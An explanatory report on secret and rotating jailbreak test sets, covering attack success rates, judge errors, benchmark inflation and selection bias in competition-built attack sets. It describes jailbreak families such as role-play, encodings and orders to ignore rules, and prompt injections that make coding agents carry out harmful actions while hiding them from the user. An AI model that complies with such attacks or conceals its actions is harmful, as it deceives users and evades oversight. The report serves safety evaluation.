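# Secret and regularly replaced jailbreak test sets held by independent evaluators

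## What a private attack set is and why evaluators want one

A private attack set is an unpublished collection of jailbreak prompts that an evaluator uses to test an AI system. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a system's safeguards, which are the measures that stop it from giving harmful help. For example, developers train the model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and they add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Independent evaluators, including government institutes, nonprofits and security companies, send a system many jailbreaks and count how many work. Some keep their prompts secret, and some also replace them from time to time, so that developers cannot prepare for the exact test.

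### From a harmful request to a score

The raw material of such a test is the seed prompt, a plain harmful request such as "write an email that tricks people into giving away their passwords". The evaluator disguises it with a jailbreak technique, perhaps by wrapping it in a role-play about a character without rules, or by encoding the text. The system answers, and a judge (a person, a program or another language model) decides whether the answer counts as harmful. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, an open benchmark for jailbreaks, wrote the attacker's task as a search for a prompt P such that

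JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

where G is the harmful goal and LLM(P) is the system's reply to the prompt. The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful responses ÷ attack attempts

Suppose an evaluator disguises each of 24 seed prompts in ten ways, for 240 attempts. If the judge marks 36 of the responses as harmful, the attack success rate is 36 ÷ 240, or 15%. The evaluator will usually also send the 24 seed prompts undisguised. If one of those gets a harmful answer, the baseline is about 4%, and the remaining 11 points are due to the disguises.

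The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with expert labels on 300 examples. A program that looks for particular strings of text agreed with the experts 56% of the time. The best judge, the language model Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time, wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless responses and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. In the example above, if 36 responses really were harmful and the judge erred at those rates, it would catch about 34 of them and add about 24 false alarms, so the evaluator would report 24% instead of 15%. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In JailbreakBench, an attack may query the system dozens of times for one goal, so its success rates are not comparable with rates measured per prompt.

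### Why a published set stops measuring much

Once people choose products by a score, or a developer's reputation depends on it, the developer has a reason to raise the score in the easiest way possible. Publishing the prompts gives the developer several easy ways to do so.

A developer can train on public attack prompts, either by accident, when a web page containing them ends up in the training data, or on purpose, when someone adds them with refusals as the correct answers. Either way, the model may learn to refuse the 240 prompts in the set but still comply with a new one. In an older test, Chao and colleagues tried the most popular template from a website that collected jailbreaks. It worked on 90% of harmful goals against Vicuna, an open model, and on none against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They thought it likely that OpenAI had patched the template because it was popular. A different attack,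 which combined a hand-tuned template with random search, succeeded on 93% of goals against GPT-3.5 and 78% against GPT-4. An evaluator who had used only the popular template would have found no successful jailbreaks of either GPT model.

Filtering is quicker still, because it doesn't require changing the model. A program compares each incoming message with the published list and blocks the matches. A looser filter blocks anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests written in the same format. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry benchmarking consortium, points out that a developer can also train a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, and that such a system may even look safer under attack than on plain requests.

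The third route requires a copy of the judge but no prompts. The developer can place the judge inside the product, run every draft answer through it and send a refusal whenever it flags one. The attack success rate then falls to zero or very near it, regardless of the underlying model. Harmful answers that the judge misses still reach users, and the test counts them as safe because it uses the same judge. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users, and rates its severity at 0.9 out of 1.

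Benchmark builders have dealt with that last problem in two ways. JailbreakBench publishes its judge and forbids anyone who submits an attack or defence from using it. For AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, MLCommons keeps secret the judge's component models, its fine-tuning data and the rule for combining the verdicts (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). A ban is workable where researchers submit their methods for inspection, but it is much harder to enforce against a company whose product is closed.

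McGregor and colleagues also scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 for longevity, meaning protection against this sort of decay. Twenty of the 26 scored 11 or less. AILuminate scored highest, at 75, followed by the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, at 52. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9. The scores are only expert estimates of how many protective practices a benchmark has adopted, and some of the scorers had helped to build AILuminate. The ranking shows that benchmark builders rarely protect their tests, but because secrecy is one of the practices counted, finding out how much protection it provides would take a different kind of measurement.

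### A list of working jailbreaks is also a tool

The other reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse. An effective attack set contains prompts that get harmful help out of real products, and anyone could copy those prompts if they were published. Maple and colleagues ask whether each possible disclosure only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. They worry most about attacks that carry over from one system to another, and about models whose weights anyone can download, because no company can patch the copies already in circulation.

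The two reasons do not always apply equally. In its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI tests leading systems against jailbreaks that are already widely accessible, in areas such as biological weapons and offensive hacking. Hiding a technique that any attacker can look up does little to prevent misuse, but an evaluator would still have reason to hide the exact prompts, since a developer could train on them. Conversely, a new jailbreak that works on every major model is dangerous to publish even if nobody ever uses it in a test.

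### The case for open prompts

In 2024 the stronger complaint was that jailbreak research was too secretive. Chao and colleagues objected that many papers withheld their prompts, used closed code or depended on commercial systems that kept changing, so other researchers could not reproduce the results. Papers also computed success rates in incompatible ways. JailbreakBench therefore required participants to publish their prompts. Its public archive stores each attack's prompts, the system's responses, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries. The benchmark covers 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to detect systems that refuse everything.

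If a paper reports a 90% success rate and its judge calls 64% of harmless responses harmful, as the string-matching program did in the judge comparison, the figure may mean very little. Readers can check it only if they have the responses and can judge them again. When Chao and colleagues ran one well-known attack, they got somewhat lower success rates than earlier work had reported, which they attributed mainly to harder test behaviours and a stricter judge.

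They also defended publication on ethical grounds. Most attack code was already public, so malicious users could make their own prompts. Most of the information requested in the test prompts was available through search engines. Developers could also make their models safer by fine-tuning them on the published jailbreaks.

At the end of 2026, the first argument still has force for well-known techniques. The second has weakened, at least for the worst harms. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes current models as already highly capable in weapons-related fields and in hacking, so a successful jailbreak may now yield much more than a search engine would. As for the third, fine-tuning on published jailbreaks may well make a model safer, but it also spoils those jailbreaks as a test.

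Most of the disagreement over whether to publish test sets is about who will use the score. McGregor and colleagues separate researchers, who need shared data to compare methods, from people who must decide whether a product is safe to deploy. JailbreakBench served researchers, for whom openness was probably the right choice. A buyer or regulator is dealing with a company that can read the same website and has a financial interest in the result. Openness also helps them less than it seems to, because a commercial system may change between runs. Rerunning the old prompts then tests a new product, and only the stored responses are still evidence about the original claim.

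### Four tests that are easy to confuse

"Secret", "regularly replaced" and "adversarial" describe different properties, and a test can have one without the others.

| Kind of test | Can developers read the prompts beforehand? | When do the attacks change? | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set | Yes | When the maintainers release a new version | Resistance to attacks that the developer may have prepared for; anyone can repeat the test |
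| Private fixed set | No, unless it leaks | Never | Resistance to prompts the developer has not seen, with the same prompts for every system |
| Private rotating set | No, unless it leaks | On the evaluator's schedule | The same, with less damage from a leak, but with harder comparisons over time |
| Live red teaming | No | After each response, as the attacker sees fit | What skilled people can achieve against this particular system; hard to repeat exactly |

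Real programmes mix these. For AILuminate, MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from one pool. Developers can request the practice set, a tenth of which is public, while the official set stays confidential and is used for grading. According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set and use to look for signs that a system has merely learned the old prompts.

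Rotating a test set does not make it adaptive. The evaluator decides when to replace the prompts, and between replacements every system gets the same ones. An adaptive attacker reads the refusal, works out what triggered it and tries again. In a preliminary study for MLCommons that Ghosh and colleagues describe, PRISM Eval used an automated tool that improves its prompts step by step, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers than AILuminate reports. A low attack success rate on a private set, rotating or not, is therefore closer to a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve than to an estimate of it.

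Some evaluators use both private test sets and public competitions. The security company Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data. It also pays members of the public to break anonymised models. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in twelve days.

### What the proposal would cost

Under this arrangement, a government institute or another independent body holds the attack set, runs it on each system and reports the score, so the public gets a result from someone other than the seller. Because the set is private, developers can't train on it and misusers can't copy it.

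Parts of this approach have already been tried. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) acted as the holder of a secret dataset and the AI company Anthropic acted as the owner of a secret model. The set-up hid each side's secret from the other. The trial used a public biology dataset and GPT-2, an old public model, as stand-ins for the secrets, so it tested the procedure and not anyone's safeguards.

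The first drawback of a private attack set is that nobody else can rerun the test. Another laboratory cannot send the same prompts and check whether it also gets 15%. JailbreakBench made the same criticism of papers that kept their prompts secret. Maple and colleagues accept this drawback and offer controlled access to authorised auditors and trusted researchers instead of open replication.

Everyone else therefore has to trust the holder. Outsiders see only a percentage in a report, so they can't tell whether a poor judge, stale prompts or a secret favour to one company has distorted it. In the earlier example, judge errors moved the score by nine points without any bad faith.

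A private attack set also becomes less secret with use. To test a system that runs on a developer's own servers, the evaluator normally has to send the prompts there, where the developer could record them. Google DeepMind has begun to work on the general problem of running tests without exposing them, and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. Even if the prompts stay hidden, a developer who sees the score and can order a new run after every change can keep the changes that improve it and drop the rest. McGregor and colleagues treat unlimited runs as a separate failure, with a severity of 0.8 out of 1, and estimate that restricting runs on demand makes that failure 70% less likely.

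## How much difference secrecy makes to the score

The direct way to measure what secrecy does is to give one model two equally hard tests, one that has been on the internet for years and one that only the evaluator has seen. If the model does better on the public test, the difference is its benchmark inflation:

inflation = score on the public test − score on the secret twin

For a jailbreak test, the subtraction is reversed because a lower attack success rate is better. A system that gives harmful answers to 5% of the prompts in a public set and 20% of those in a matching secret set has an inflation of 15 points. Making a matching set is hard. If the secret set is more difficult for a reason unrelated to secrecy, the difference will look like inflation when it isn't.

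### Two public tests rebuilt in secret

In 2024 two groups made such twins, one for school mathematics and one for general knowledge. These are still the most careful measurements of the effect, although neither test covers jailbreaks and the models tested are now several generations old.

The mathematics test was GSM8k, about 8,500 school problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the data company Scale AI built a matching test called GSM1k. Annotators looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one of similar difficulty, without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale discarded it if the answers differed. A further audit, and cuts to make the answers similar in size to GSM8k's,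 left 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems.

GSM1k appeared to match GSM8K closely. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be a little easier.

Some models still did worse on it, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families had a gap at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time had little or none. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k problems word for word tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was moderate (Spearman's r² = 0.36), so memorisation is probably only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had seen GSM8k too but could do the arithmetic anyway, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model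 without a gap and it would be odd for a company to clean the training data of just one model.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard for the twin. A holdout is a part of a dataset that its makers set aside from the start. Most public tests don't have one, so Haimes and colleagues wrote a substitute afterwards, which they call a retro-holdout. Their target was the misconceptions category of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of popular false beliefs (one question asks how to get rid of the smell of a skunk). They accepted the new questions only after four statistical tests had failed to tell them from the old ones:

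- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release had to score about the same on both sets.
- The new questions had to be about as similar to each other in meaning, by a numerical measure, as a random draw from the two sets combined.
- BERT, a small language model that they trained to sort old questions from new, had to do no better than chance. It got 53.7% right, against 50% for guessing.
- People who saw two old questions and one new one had to do no better than chance at finding the new one. They found it 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

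Haimes and colleagues ran 20 models on both sets. Scores were inflated by up to 16 percentage points. The inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

The first of the four tests is weaker than it sounds. The three old models' scores differed by only 1 to 3 points between the sets, but for two of them the margin of error was 7 or 8 points, nearly as large as Mistral 7B's inflation. Old models are also weak, and may fail moderately hard and very hard questions alike. Haimes and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and compare it to giving a schoolchild two exams that differ only in how advanced their hardest questions are. They tried to compensate by giving the old models hints and several guesses. These weaknesses can't easily explain the 16-point gap, but they leave more doubt about the smaller ones.

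They also ran their checks on 50 GSM1k problems that Scale had published, and found a small but detectable difference from GSM8k. Some of the score gaps Scale found could therefore come from differences between the two test sets rather than from memorisation, although humans solved a higher share of the GSM1k problems, which suggests that GSM1k is not harder.

The two groups got different results for the big commercial models, whose scores were clearly inflated on TruthfulQA but barely inflated on GSM8k. A plausible reason is that a model can work out a math problem it has never seen, whereas it mostly has to know the answer to a question about a particular popular myth. If so, secrecy makes less difference to the score when a model can use a general skill to answer new questions.

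### Is refusing more like arithmetic or trivia?

A model that has learned to refuse only certain wordings will score much worse on a secret test set than on a public one. The scores will be the same if the model has learned to recognise a request for weapons instructions under any disguise, because it will then refuse new jailbreaks as reliably as old ones.

At one extreme, GPT-3.5 always resisted the popular jailbreak template described earlier but usually gave way to a different attack. The gap between those two success rates is many times larger than anything in the mathematics study, but the second attack was also much more sophisticated, so it was not a twin of the first. At the other extreme, some developers don't seem to prepare for public jailbreaks at all. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on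 DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area FAR.AI tested. Secrecy would make almost no difference against a system like that, because nearly every attack works.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an intermediate case. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in auto mode a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks each of its actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic the ones that the classifier missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

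If Anthropic had only patched the examples it was shown, results on the hidden set would not have improved. The pilot therefore suggests that fixes for known attacks carry over to new ones to a considerable degree. But it doesn't measure how much seeing attacks in advance inflates the score, because the overall miss rate, which fell from 12% to 7%, combines attacks Anthropic had seen with those it hadn't. The attacks were also harmful actions for a classifier to block, rather than jailbreak prompts.

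A proper comparison would run the same systems on matched public and secret jailbreak sets. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published one, although suitable test sets exist. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of safeguards against national security and public safety risks, has a public and a private set, both written by expert red teamers (people who attack a system to test it). The public set contains 500 adversarial prompts, each with a harmless counterpart and four to seven questions for judging the response. *FORTRESS* reports results for 26 models on the public set, and scores for the same models on the private set would provide much of the missing comparison. AILuminate's practice and official sets, which come from one pool, would allow a similar comparison.

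On the day of release, no developer has trained on the public set, so any difference between scores on the public and secret sets must come from the prompts themselves. An evaluator could measure that difference first and then check whether it grows. Haimes and colleagues suggest a similar approach for benchmarks in general, which involves holding back some of the data, routinely comparing scores on the two parts, and retiring the benchmark once the inflation is statistically significant.

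The sets would also have to be large. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. In the earlier example of 240 attempts and a 15% success rate, the difference between two such sets would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way, even with a perfect judge, so a 5-point inflation could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,450 attempts on each set. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, but ten disguises of the same request are not, so even more attempts would be needed.

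The newest large comparison of safeguards also does not settle how much secrecy affects scores. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that combines five tests and rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Four of the tests are public, including a version of *FORTRESS*. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. It is unclear from that description whether developers can read the prompts. By contrast, the company explicitly labels one dataset in its separate Decision Index as private.

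If the adversarial prompts are secret and a model ranks much lower on them than on the public tests, it may have trained on the public prompts, or it may just be bad at recognizing disguised requests. Distinguishing between these explanations from the rankings would require a comparable public set of adversarial prompts.

### Expert estimates of how long a test lasts

There are few direct measurements, and the longevity scores from BenchRisk, the rating system of McGregor and colleagues, are at best an indirect substitute. BenchRisk treats each way a benchmark can mislead its users as a risk, calculated as severity times likelihood. The likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and each protective practice removes a share of what remains, so two practices that each halve it leave a quarter. Practices can reduce severity in the same way. The benchmark earns points for the total reduction in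 risk.

To build the system, McGregor and colleagues went through the benchmarks' public documentation and listed 196 protective practices. Only AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI scored above 28 for longevity. GSM8k and TruthfulQA, the two tests that researchers rebuilt in secret, scored just 5 and 0. Those low scores fit the inflation found in both tests, but a fair check would also need researchers to secretly rebuild a benchmark with a high score.

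The numbers are imprecise, as expert estimates tend to be. When five of the scorers independently rated the same benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 practices. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53.

McGregor and colleagues looked for evidence that high-longevity benchmarks last longer in practice. They took the seven benchmarks that were at least a year old and had a human score for comparison, and looked at how quickly AI systems improved until one beat the humans. Progress was slow on the private ARC-AGI from 2019 to mid-2024 and faster on all the others. The researchers rightly call the sample far too small for conclusions. ARC-AGI's puzzles may also have been harder for the AI systems of those years, in which case progress would have been slow even if every puzzle had been public.

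### Attackers who adapt

Perfect secrecy would stop a developer from training on the test, but it wouldn't solve the larger problem that real attackers use other attacks. A recent example involves Anthropic's coding agent and prompt injection, an attack hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic reported a 0.00% success rate for a hidden set of such attacks on its Opus 5 model in auto mode. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported 60 to 80% for targeted attempts on a small sample. According to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic responded that the behaviour is working as designed, so Anthropic and wunderwuzzi may disagree about what counts as a failure.

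Both figures can be correct. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. It had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test measured whether those attacks carried over to newer systems. If none of 72 randomly chosen scenarios works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of *similar* scenarios would. The 4% doesn't apply to someone who designs an attack for Opus 5 itself and revises it after each failure, because that person isn't choosing at random from similar scenarios.

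The hidden set was still useful for comparing products. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the corresponding mode of Codex, the company's programming agent. A buyer could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's agent resisted these attacks better, but not that it was impossible to hijack.

An attacker can do better than the published rate just by trying repeatedly, without adapting. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt on its private chemical weapons test has a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

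In practice, repeated attempts are not independent. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, ran a test in December 2026 with 735 dangerous requests selected from real conversations. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents. The average model complied in about 15% of runs, but it complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests, so repetition alone nearly doubled its rate. The weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If its runs had been independent, the second figure would have been about 95%, so a model that refuses a request once is more likely than average to refuse it again.

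FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, which is closer to what a defender needs to know. In July 2026, testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but could not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a success rate per prompt, a cost estimate accounts for an attacker's persistence, but it depends on the testers' skill, and another team might find a cheaper attack.

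## Where the attacks come from and how they are chosen

The choice of attacks can greatly change a model's score. In FAR.AI's stress test, low-skill attackers nearly always jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). But in the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, the same model gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain harmful requests. The two tests also used different requests and judges, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference in results.

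Evaluators get their attacks mainly by collecting known techniques, holding competitions and keeping the attacks that worked, or writing programs that combine techniques automatically.

### Collecting known techniques

MLCommons built its jailbreak test on top of AILuminate, which has a practice set and a private set of plain harmful requests. MLCommons sorts these requests into twelve hazard categories, which Ghosh and colleagues group into physical harms, non-physical harms and harms that depend on context, such as bad medical advice. A system's grade depends on how often it responds unsafely compared with a fixed reference system. "Good" means between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Poor" means more than three times. "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of about 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference system.

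In October 2025 MLCommons released a draft benchmark that added publicly known jailbreaks to these requests and reported the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

Suppose one system responds unsafely to 20% of plain requests and 25% of disguised ones, while another responds unsafely to 1% of plain requests and 25% of disguised ones. They are equally unsafe under attack, but their resilience gaps are 5 and 24 percentage points because the first had weak safeguards to begin with, while the second had working safeguards that the jailbreaks defeated.

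Maple and colleagues describe how MLCommons built version 1.0. MLCommons sent the practice prompts, not the private ones, to 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely. It ranked these prompts by how many systems answered safely and took the top 75 in each hazard category. Two reviewers then picked 24 per category, preferring short, direct requests that were easy to disguise. The team left out specialised advice, where a safe answer only needs a disclaimer, which left 11 categories and 264 seed prompts.

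This screening removes requests that every system refuses and favours those that most systems refuse. That suits a jailbreak test, which needs requests that systems would normally refuse. But it also means the baseline rates are weak evidence of how systems handle, for example, questions about violent crime in general.

MLCommons took all its attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, sorted them into eight categories by how they work, and implemented at least one from each. Many attacks have adjustable settings, so the team tested different ones on about 15 other prompts and three models, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. The team implemented twelve attacks but left one out of the results because the judge could not handle it. MLCommons keeps the identities of the other eleven secret.

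Maple and colleagues also chose the systems by rule. They took the open-weight chat models with the most downloads in the previous month on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. This gave them ten models, but they dropped two when the hosting service changed what it offered. They left closed models for later, partly because using open ones let MLCommons control who kept copies of the prompts.

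An automated judge made up of several language models gave each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treated the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much it helped someone carry it out. In most categories, a response that scored 2 on either scale counted as unsafe.

Across the eight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had negative gaps. Maple and colleagues suggest that these systems may have misunderstood the disguised requests or recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or that the judge may have misunderstood disguised answers. They can't tell from their data which explanation is correct.

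The results also depended heavily on the type of attack. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0 to 14.9% for encodings, small changes to the text and direct orders to ignore the rules. A test set made up only of role-play and template attacks would have produced nearly twice the overall rate. The mix of attacks reflects which techniques MLCommons chose to implement, and there is no reason to expect real attackers to use them in the same proportions.

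Some of the figures are based on very few unsafe responses. Violent crime had the largest resilience gap, with unsafe responses rising from 1.56% to 16.67%. With 24 seed prompts and eight systems, the 1.56% baseline is three unsafe responses out of 192.

The judge's errors are a more serious problem. On 859 responses that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because even a perfectly safe system would then get an unsafe rate of 37.9%, and the reported rates are far lower. The labelled responses were presumably much harder to judge than typical ones, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the published scores.

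### Keeping what worked in a competition

A competition can uncover attacks that nobody has catalogued. Gray Swan selects some of the successful attacks from its public competitions to make fixed tests. Its Agent Red Teaming (ART) set is for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as databases and online shops. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios in March and April 2025, and that more than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded. In one scenario, participants tried to make an agent acting as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records.

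Gray Swan built the test set by filtering the successful attacks with a stricter judge, then sampling up to five for each combination of scenario and model. This produced 4,700 attacks, out of a possible 4,840 for 22 models and 44 scenarios. Nearly every combination must therefore have supplied its full five, and no single model's attacks dominate the set.

Gray Swan then tested 19 models on the set. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20 to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke them in close to 100%.

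The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a later Gray Swan competition, tested only prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

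Those rates don't apply directly to real products. The attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers usually don't have this information. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters, so Dziemian and colleagues measured the models without some of the protection that customers may have.

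The reusable test set contains 2,679 attacks, with up to nine successful ones sampled for each combination of model and scenario. Unlike in ART, many combinations had fewer successes than the limit. The set includes 344 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 on Claude Opus 4.5.

The competition also produced fewer separate ideas than successful attacks. About 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity. One participant submitted 63 successful attacks that were small variations on a single template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

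Gray Swan has held 19 competitions since September 2024 and uses them as a source of attacks for its regular tests. In early December 2026, the Frontier Hazard Tracker of Gray Swan gave these chances of a jailbreak succeeding in one attempt:

| Model | Help with chemical weapons | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

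In the November 2026 competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. The average of 2.8% includes attempts by everyone else, so it would change with different participants.

### The problem with past successes

An attack usually works best on the model it was developed against. A test set made up of past successful attacks therefore puts the models they succeeded on at a disadvantage. This is a form of selection bias, a distortion caused by how a sample was chosen.

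Suppose an evaluator wants to compare models A and B, which are equally robust. Half of the attacks in the set once broke model A and the other half once broke a third model, C. Each attack succeeds 60% of the time on the model it came from and 15% of the time on any other. The attack success rates are then:

A: ½ × 60% + ½ × 15% = 37.5%

B: ½ × 15% + ½ × 15% = 15%

Model A looks two and a half times as easy to break as model B, but only because people attacked A while making the test set.

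The simplest correction is to leave out A's own attacks when scoring A, which lowers its rate to 15%. But then A and B are tested on different sets, and if the attacks from C were weaker than those from A, A would look too good. An evaluator could avoid both problems by taking all the attacks from models it won't rank, although those attacks may be less effective against the models people care about.

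In ART, the bias has a large effect on the most striking result, that nearly every scenario produced a violation once Gray Swan had tried 100 attacks. The set has about 107 attacks per scenario, and for a model that was in the competition, about five of them had already broken that model in the same scenario, so a violation was to be expected. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are better evidence, because neither was in the competition and the attacks worked well on them too. Even those two were at some disadvantage, since the competition included other models from Google and OpenAI, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

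Dziemian and colleagues reran their set on the 13 competition models and two others. They included each model's own attacks so that every model faced the same set, and they published how many attacks each model supplied, so the effect of including them can be estimated. They report that at least half of the attacks from the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model, and that several weaker models had similar rates. The last column below excludes each model's own attacks, on the assumption that between half and all of them worked again.

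| Model tested | Own attacks in the set | Success rate on the full set | Estimated rate without own attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 53% | 48–53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 315 | 51% | 44–51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 | 45% | 37–44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 2.5% | 0.9–1.7% |

The correction hardly affects the ranking, but it matters when comparing an old model with its successor. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, did 29 points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Up to 8 of those points may be due to attacks developed against the older model, so the real improvement on this set could be as small as 21 points. Any test that uses attacks from an earlier competition will tend to favor newer models in the same way.

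The set is also biased in favour of the most robust models. Most of its attacks had succeeded against models that were easy to break, and such attacks rarely work on robust ones. The attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. If the set had included the same number of attacks that had broken each model, all the success rates would probably have been higher. No mix is obviously correct, so a success rate of 2.5% is hard to interpret without a description of the set.

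MLCommons has a rule against this kind of bias, under which it doesn't test a model that helped to create or tune the attacks. It broke the rule once by accident. One attack used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to generate its prompts, and the same model was among the eight tested. Maple and colleagues noticed after they had run the tests, left the model in, and worked out the largest effect that this attack could have had. Let R be the model's unsafe-response rate over all eleven attacks. If the affected attack had worked every time, the average for the other ten would be:

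(11R − 1) ÷ 10 = R − (1 − R) ÷ 10

For example, a rate of 40% would fall to 34%. Maple and colleagues say that the correction would not change the model's grade. However, the Qwen model was also one of the three they used to tune the attacks' settings. That may have raised its score on all eleven attacks, and removing one doesn't correct for it.

### Building attacks from parts

FAR.AI avoids much of this bias by generating attacks without first checking which models they break. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes a toolkit of 67 building blocks: 23 ways of framing a harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 transformations such as encodings, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. Most of the ideas came from papers, code repositories and online forums. FAR.AI wrote its own versions because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate publicly.

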